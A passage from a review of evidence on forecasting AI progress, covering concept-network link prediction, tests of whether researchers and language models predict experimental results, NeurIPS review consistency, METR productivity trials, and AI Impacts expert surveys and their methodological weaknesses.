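These scores are less impressive than they look. A rule that only added up the links each concept already had beat some of the machine learning methods. Much of the task is therefore predicting that popular concepts will gain more links. The ten most connected concepts included "real world" and "experimental result", which can appear in a paper on anything. As Krenn and colleagues say, a predicted link doesn't show whether the work will matter, and the most predictable links may be the least surprising. The method also can't predict a concept that nobody has named yet.

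A program can also get a high ranking score and still produce many false alarms when true links are rare. *SCoR* (Wang, Sun and Guo, 2026) used 187,848 computer vision papers to predict actual relations between concepts, such as one method using or replacing another. Only 47,433 of about 25 billion possible pairs formed their first such relation in the test year. The program scored 0.95 on the measure Krenn and colleagues used, but only 12 of its top 100 predictions came true. That is far better than chance, but its top 10,000 predictions still contained only about 1% of the new relations.

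The relations that matter most to a forecaster, in which one concept replaces or contradicts another, were the hardest to predict. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could predict the type of 46,466 new relations, of which only 298 were of this kind. Their best model scored about 0.11 out of 1 at identifying these, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The replacement of LSTMs by transformers, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, is an example.

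Other recent work tries to predict more than whether two concepts will be linked. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) also predict how often two concepts will appear together, mainly in quantum computing. Despite the title, they say they forecast only the conditions that come before breakthroughs, and they find that many new links soon disappear. In *Bridging Concepts*, Shin and Whang (2026) use language models to predict which unlinked concepts will have a high impact once researchers connect them. They report better results than earlier methods on papers from three conferences on data mining and information retrieval. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but high impact within a research community does not necessarily mean a new AI ability.

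### Combinations that failed

People study AlexNet and the Riemann proof because they succeeded, and few write histories of the many combinations that led nowhere. In 2010 a forecaster could not have known that neural networks, graphics chips and labelled photographs would be an important combination. Early signs of success are easy to find in hindsight, but the failed combinations may have had equally promising signs.

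Failures in AI often leave no public record. As Karl and colleagues point out, machine learning researchers who don't know that an idea has failed may waste time and computing power trying it again. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried Astra on other major mathematics problems without success, but the announcement of the results did not give the number. If Astra solved ten problems out of 15, a forecaster should expect many more to be solved soon, but if it solved ten out of 1,000, any particular problem is much less likely to be solved soon.

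Near-simultaneous discoveries are some evidence that the timing of advances is not pure luck. Karl and colleagues mention GoogLeNet and VGG, two influential image recognition networks that teams developed independently at about the same time. In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results on fluid equations on the same day that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. When several teams make similar advances at the same time, they are probably responding to the same conditions, such as better models or cheaper computing. A forecaster can watch those conditions without guessing who will succeed. But the teams may also have influenced one another. Alpöge says that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that the Navier–Stokes problem would soon be solved.

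## Experiments: can researchers predict results in their own area?

Even when several teams respond to the same conditions, each has to choose which ideas to try. In several studies, researchers judged which ideas would work before the results were known, and they mostly did badly. This is surprising if practice with quick feedback builds reliable intuition, as Kahneman and Klein argued, because many AI experiments produce results within days.

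### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. Researchers and AI systems read descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and predicted which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. Both results in a pair came from the same paper, which made the comparison fairer, and the papers came from leading conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics.

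For the human test, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics. They had published about 19 papers on average, and 68% of them had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. The best researchers from each topic, taken together, were right on 60.0% of the pairs.

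Even the 60% is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers by their scores on the same pairs, about nine per topic. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. (The researchers' answers probably overlapped more than independent guesses would, which lowers that figure somewhat.)

The sample is too small to show that researchers have no skill. A score of 22 out of 45 would be unsurprising if the true accuracy of a majority vote were anywhere between about 35% and 63%. Wen and colleagues also call the 45 pairs challenging, and their own AI system did worse on them than on the full test set, so researchers might do better on ordinary pairs. Nine minutes with a summary is also much less than most people would spend before committing months of work to an idea. But the researchers were tested on their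 own topics, where specialists should have their greatest advantage, and they showed no sign of one.

The AI system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a tool for searching papers and extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%, and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The system beat the researchers by seven pairs, which could be luck, but the 77% comes from a large sample.

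Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little or no better. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times. A model that made a new random guess each time would score 25%, so 52% may reflect a little real knowledge, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing.

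In a trial on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42% without the search tool, 39% when the tool supplied only abstracts, and 53% when it supplied summaries based on whole papers. The abstracts made the model favour older ideas. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that skimming abstracts to keep up with the volume of research could also mislead forecasters.

Authors seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a system could also score well just by recognising which idea was new. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy depended little on whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

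### Later tests of AI predictors

Much smaller models can learn the same task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of language-processing methods and used most of them to train models with 8 billion parameters. The best of these got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. A pair counted as right only if the model chose the correct idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing independently each time would score 25%.

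The training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method were winning at the time, and the test did not entirely measure forecasting. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, with results from 2024 onwards, no model reached 50%. That set differed from the training data in both subject and date, so either could explain the drop. One model's explanations for its choices often cited an idea being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. On the test set of Wen and colleagues, the best small model scored 67.5%, below their own trained system's score.

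In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict scores, because choosing between two ideas does not require estimating how much better one of them is. The experiments began with working programs for eight past machine learning contests. Three of the models proposed and carried out 288 changes to these programs, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. All five models saw the code, the current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. After leaving out failed runs and unusable answers, Bansal and colleagues analysed 269 changes.

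| Model | Share of variation explained | Right about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% |

Without special training, the models predicted results clearly better than chance. Longer reasoning helped the strongest three. But all five underestimated large changes. When a change raised the score by two standard deviations, even Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of only about 1.2. Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation on a task about abusive comments but 39% on one about recognising dog breeds. In the dog task, GPT-6 Astra suggested a much stronger penalty on complexity as a change that would make the program worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a lower score, but the score rose by one standard deviation.

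Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, in a small experiment that had to finish within 15 minutes. Part of the unexplained variation is therefore due to chance, which no predictor could have foreseen. They did not test people on the same changes, so it is unknown whether current models predict such results better than researchers do. Training a large language model can take months, and the study does not show that anyone can predict the results of such long runs equally well.

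### Ratings before and after the work

The unpublished projects that Wen and colleagues used were part of a larger experiment, which Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) describe in full in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Language-processing researchers and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed new ways of prompting language models, and expert reviewers had rated the proposals. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of them to 43 other researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. New reviewers rated the results without knowing whether a person or the AI system had proposed the idea.

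The table gives the average effectiveness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the correlation between the ideas' ratings before and after the work.

| Source of ideas | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (19 ideas) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| AI (24 ideas) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

Reviewers rated the AI system's ideas above the human ideas at first, but not after researchers had tried them. The human ideas then scored higher on average, though with so few projects the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers had predicted the average for human ideas almost perfectly, but their ratings were almost no help in predicting which of those ideas would do well. For AI ideas, they also got the average wrong, and their ratings of how exciting the ideas were had a negative correlation (−0.32) with the later ratings.

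Correlations based on about 20 ideas are imprecise, so a moderate ability to predict which ideas would succeed might not show up. Reviewers also judged different things before and after the work was done. Beforehand, many assumed that the method would be effective and asked whether it would then be interesting. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Researchers also replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring in six of the AI projects, which may have affected the results, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

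### When two committees judge the same paper

Reviewers disagree even about finished work. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees made different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

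The committees agreed even less about the best work. One highlighted 29 papers and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A forecaster who reads only the papers a conference highlights would therefore read a mostly different set if another committee had chosen them.

The growth of the field does not seem to have caused this disagreement. Submissions rose more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the rate was about the same, at 26% in 2014 and 23% in 2021. The 2014 experiment covered only 166 papers, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change.

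A committee judges quality and interest, not whether a result will hold up or turn out to be important. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but rejected papers with higher scores did receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this difference may arise because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation.

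The experiments also help interpret the results of Si and colleagues. In 2021, the two committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.59. That much disagreement between reviewers would weaken any link between ratings before and after a project, but would probably not reduce a strong link to almost nothing.

Authors were also poor forecasters, even though they know their own papers best. In a survey at the 2021 conference, the median author gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 26%. The published acceptance rate would have been a much better forecast, so this error looks more like overconfidence than missing knowledge. Co-authors also disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

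### Forecasting how much AI helps

Forecasters have also predicted the results of trials that measured how useful AI is to people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Before the results were known, 54 machine learning experts and 34 economics experts read a detailed description of the trial and predicted its outcome. They were paid small amounts for accuracy.

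| Forecast or result | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% |
| Machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The experts expected a task that takes an hour without AI to take about 37 minutes with it, but in the trial it took about 71. The uncertainty range for the measured effect was 2% to 39% longer, far from the forecasts. Experts in machine learning forecast no better than experts in economics. The developers had the most relevant experience and came closest, but even after finishing they believed AI had saved them time. They did have some skill at forecasting how long each task would take, since their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

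Becker and colleagues found signs that the setting explained much of the slowdown. The projects were large and old, the developers already knew them well, and AI often missed unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The experts knew roughly what the tools could do on benchmarks, but to predict the trial's result they also needed to know how the tools would work in this setting. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI slowed down other developers or would keep slowing down the ones in the trial.

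Later evidence suggests that AI soon became more useful. In a second experiment, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which removed some of the cases where it would have helped most. METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured, and treats the figures as very weak evidence.

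Surveys give much higher estimates. The median respondent to a survey published in May 2026 reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew how unreliable such estimates had been, reported the smallest gains in value. In retrospect, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although METR's first trial had measured a slowdown at about that time. Both results may be right, because the respondents and the trial's developers did different work, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on users' own estimates.

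By late 2026 some forecasts were wrong in the other direction. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated speed-ups of up to 12 times for their own work, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR gave those answers little weight, partly because a company does not progress 12 times as fast when each person works 12 times as fast. The same forecasters could therefore have been too optimistic about AI's help in 2025 and too pessimistic in 2026, and correcting for a constant bias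 would not have fixed both errors.

A trial outside software also surprised most forecasters. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four), so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

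Superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for the group with AI. The specialists who knew the laboratory work best forecast 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. After learning the result, forecasters expected a success rate of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. A repeat would help show whether they learned the right lesson or became too cautious after one surprise.

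### From single ideas to the pace of a field

The pace of a whole field may be predictable even if researchers can't pick which single ideas will succeed, since errors about separate ideas may average out. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of human ideas well, although they could not say which ideas would succeed. Forecasters also came close to the overall rate of disagreement in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, without needing to know which papers would divide the committees. Before the results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, Lawrence guessed 20%, and the median answer on a forecasting platform was around 30%. The actual figure was 26%.

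But averages can be hard to predict too. The developer trial measured an average over 246 tasks, and the machine learning experts were still wrong by 57 percentage points. They misjudged how useful AI would be in that setting. This error affected most of the tasks in the same direction, so more tasks would not have cancelled it out. A timeline can be wrong in the same way if forecasters misjudge something that affects every line of research, such as how much AI will speed up researchers.

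Predicting which ideas will succeed also matters more when a few of them account for most of the progress, as the switch from LSTMs to transformers did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A forecaster who could not recognise in 2017 that transformers would succeed had few other advances of that size to average over. When any of several methods would be enough, a forecaster who cannot rank them can still estimate when one will work from how often similar attempts have succeeded.

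AI systems that predict experimental results could speed up research as well as help people forecast it. Under the simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues use, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest gives about 70% of the improvement over a random choice that the best idea would give. A company that cannot test every idea would therefore get more progress from the same computing power. Forecasters who extrapolate from years when researchers could do little to predict results would then underestimate the pace of progress.

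## Surveys: what AI researchers expect and how their answers have held up

Researchers may judge the pace of their whole field well even when they cannot tell which of two ideas will work. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1972. The largest and longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

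### Who answered and what they predicted

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers by emailing people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2016 the organisers contacted 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied (21%). In 2023 they wrote to authors from six venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), which fell to 1,580 after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

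The main question is when machines, without help, will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence. A smaller group of respondents is asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases respondents should consider only feasibility, not adoption. In 2023 each respondent also estimated when four tasks from a list of 39 narrower ones, such as folding laundry, would become feasible for AI. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year.

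The table shows when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates for the first three surveys, and Portfolio gives those for the 2024 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
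| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved enormously in those six years. Over the next 15 months or so, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Yet for the 32 narrower tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their general impression of AI more than their views on particular steps in its progress.

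A survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019 fits the period when forecasts changed little. They contacted 2,652 authors, about 20% of whom replied, and asked about a slightly easier target: machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also matched the answers of 49 people who had responded in 2016. Their forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2062 to 2076, even as transformers were becoming the standard method in language processing, though the change could be chance in so small a group.

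### From three numbers to one curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. The 2047 date is the year this average reaches 50%, which is not the same as the median researcher's date. If three researchers' curves were at 10%, 20% and 90% in 2050, for example, the average would be 40% but the median would be 20%.

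Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much such choices matter. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that match every answer exactly, but the combined forecast barely changed because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

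The method of combining the curves matters more. When AI Impacts averages them, the forecast for automating every occupation does not reach 80% until 2843, because respondents who think full automation very unlikely hold the average down for centuries. Taking the median instead gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski uses the median but has very little confidence that it is the better choice. The fitted probabilities of automating every occupation by 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, so neither method describes a typical researcher.

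Adamczewski also treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question, and pools the answers with equal weight. The pooled answers give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 figure from the same survey. Nearly all of this difference comes from including the occupation question, since the change of method alone hardly affects the 50% date.

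The published graphs also made researchers look more united than they were. The narrow band around the curve measured uncertainty about the average opinion, so it shrank as more people replied. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### The same question in different words

AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the years, and the other half get fixed years and supply the probabilities. The two wordings ask about the same curve, so they should agree. Adamczewski lists the median raw answers from 2023:

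| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who were asked for a year expected a 50% chance that AI could do every task in 20 years, but those who were asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. In the curves fitted to these answers, the 50% point is 17 years away for the first wording and 34 for the second. This difference is larger than the change in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts assigns the wordings at random, so the two groups should be about equally knowledgeable about AI. It gives both wordings equal weight because nobody knows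 which one produces better forecasts.

The gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations is even larger, and harder to justify, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. In an earlier version of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several explanations. Only the task question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question has people first consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may make full automation seem harder. Some people may also think of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions rule that out. None of these explanations depends much on how many papers a respondent has read or how many subfields they understand.

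Some of the combined answers contradict each other. In 2016, respondents who had done their first degree in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task within 30 years, but did not expect the job of AI researcher to be automatable for 109 years. Those who had done theirs in North America gave 74 and 124 years.

Readers usually see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

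Wording does not always have such large effects. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, four versions of a question about human extinction or similar outcomes had median answers of 5% or 10% in 2023. Predicted dates for vaguely imagined abilities seem especially unstable, and researchers disagree about whether some of these abilities already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it impossible. Just over half thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

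### Milestones that have come due

Forecasts about narrower tasks are easier to check. In 2016, respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and they gave 20 of them at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years. They expected AI to translate languages well by 2024 and to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models did both by those dates.

Zhang and colleagues checked how many milestones on the 2016 list had been reached by 1 January 2022. The forecasts implied about 3.9, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, and the actual number was two. The table adds later results in mathematics, using dates from Grace, Stewart and colleagues for 2023 and from Todd for 2024.

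| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the Angry Birds AI contest against the best people | 2016 | mid-2020 | Not by January 2022 |
| Beat top poker players | 2016 | mid-2021 | July 2019 |
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | 2016 | late 2033 | March 2020 |
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | 2019 | 2024 | March 2020 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | By 2026 |
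| Solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 |

The early results suggest that researchers judged the overall pace fairly well but the individual milestones badly. They expected the Atari milestone 13 years too late and the Angry Birds milestone, which involves a game where players knock down structures with a catapult, too early. These errors partly cancelled out in the total, as expected from the averaging argument, although a range of 1 to 7 is easy to hit. Respondents made the Atari forecast in 2019, about six months before DeepMind published the result. The work was probably well under way by then, but it was not yet in any paper they could have read.

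The errors in mathematics all go the same way, so they do not cancel out. Respondents in December 2024 thought AI would take about 30 years to solve a problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list, but it took less than two. They also put the date about four years later than respondents had in 2023, even though AI had reached silver-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in between. Over the same period, the expected date for machines outdoing people at every task moved five years earlier, to 2042, twelve years before the date for the mathematics problem. These two forecasts are an odd pair, though they do not strictly contradict each other, because people had not solved those problems either.

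The forecasts for publishable theorems and for famous problems were both about two decades too late. Errors this large and this similar probably had a common cause, though one alone could have been bad luck. As the case of AI mathematics suggests, respondents may have underestimated how strongly several lines of research would reinforce one another. Opinion was also more divided than a single date implies. Sarma and colleagues note that in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81% chance or more of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

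It is also unclear whether forecasts in earlier surveys were moving in the right direction. In 2019 researchers gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones that Zhang and colleagues compared. The forecast for the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier, and the forecast for a bestselling novel written by AI moved from 2059 to 2034. But when AI Impacts compared its later surveys with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of the disagreement is due to method, because the two teams combined answers differently and Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would publicly achieve each milestone, not when it would become feasible.

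Researchers who predict milestones accurately may not predict human-level AI accurately. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when respondents expected AI to reach particular milestones and when they expected human-level AI, so even a complete score for the milestone forecasts would not identify whose timelines to trust.

### Do different specialists give different answers?

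Researchers from different subfields differ only slightly in their forecasts on average, though they should disagree systematically if narrow knowledge shaped their answers. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh that used an almost identical question. The median date was 2057 for machine learning researchers, 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. In 2023, researchers who published at the four newly added venues held views similar to those of researchers from the original two. In 2016, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a person's date.

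Forecasts did vary with where respondents had studied. In 2016 the combined forecast of those with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. In 2023 respondents from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. These researchers publish at the same conferences, so differences in technical knowledge probably don't explain the gap. The similarity between subfields could mean that specialist knowledge makes little difference to such a broad question, or that everyone outside a given specialty relies on the same general impression of progress.

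AI researchers don't seem to know their own occupation's prospects especially well. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that the most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), followed by jobs in the natural and social sciences (77) and in healthcare (56). By 2026, AI had exceeded forecasts most clearly in mathematics.

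AI researchers also disagree about what drives progress. Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. On average, respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But answers for every input ranged widely. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some had misunderstood the question.

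Specialists may also mislead a forecaster about what their colleagues think. In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-processing researchers for their own views and for their guesses about everyone else's. The researchers guessed that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many colleagues thought that linguistic structure was important. The specialists closest to language models were therefore mostly doubtful about scaling about six months before ChatGPT came out.

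Something similar may be true of timelines. In 2023, 44% of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 46% thought they disagreed a moderate amount. Only 10% said "a lot", although their forecasts varied widely.

### Who replies, and how far to trust them

The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% had answered in 2023, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might have ignored the invitation. If 10% of people reply and half of them hold some view, the share of the whole group that holds it could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

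The true bias is probably much smaller. In 2016 the organisers paid respondents, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and did not mention its subject in the invitation. They then looked up 399 people who had not replied and found that they differed only slightly from respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. In 2023 most groups again replied at similar rates. In the 2019 survey, respondents were cited less often than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. These checks can't show whether people with the same background but different opinions were equally likely to reply.

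A more serious gap is the shortage of people from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that they are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Their views may differ from those of academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If that happens, the academics who dominate these surveys will know less and less about the most capable systems.

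Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and its history, but that their expertise is in AI research and they may lack forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues were more hopeful about the surveys in 2017. They acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-term study, but thought that AI researchers could use regular trends and that averaging many guesses would help.

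The mathematics forecasts, however, suggest that respondents share some large errors, which averaging cannot remove. It is also unclear whether respondents extrapolate from past progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave for every task, but far from the 93 years they gave for every occupation. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so most had also seen little of the field's history.

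Todd reviewed predictions about the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that AI experts underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the general public did. This supports asking researchers about the next year or two, because they can relate those questions to systems they have used. It is a weak reason to trust their forecast of 2042 for every task over their forecast of 2098 for every occupation, or to trust either date over other forecasters' dates.

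## Forecasting tournaments and panels: specialists against generalists

AI Impacts surveys only AI researchers, so its results cannot show whether anyone else would have done better. In forecasting tournaments and panels, specialists and superforecasters answer the same questions, often with rewards for accuracy. If knowledge of AI research is as important as the three limits imply, specialists should clearly outperform superforecasters on questions about AI.

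### A contest decided in one day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting AI's scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, far outside the range they thought likely, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

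The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model whose results appeared on the day the question resolved. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. A score that depends so heavily on one result is a poor measure of the forecasters' skill.

Lack of effort does not explain the error. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The group gave AI only about a one in four chance of exceeding 50% on MATH by 2026. Steinhardt suspects that typical machine learning researchers would have done even worse. When the team released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

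### The 2022 tournament

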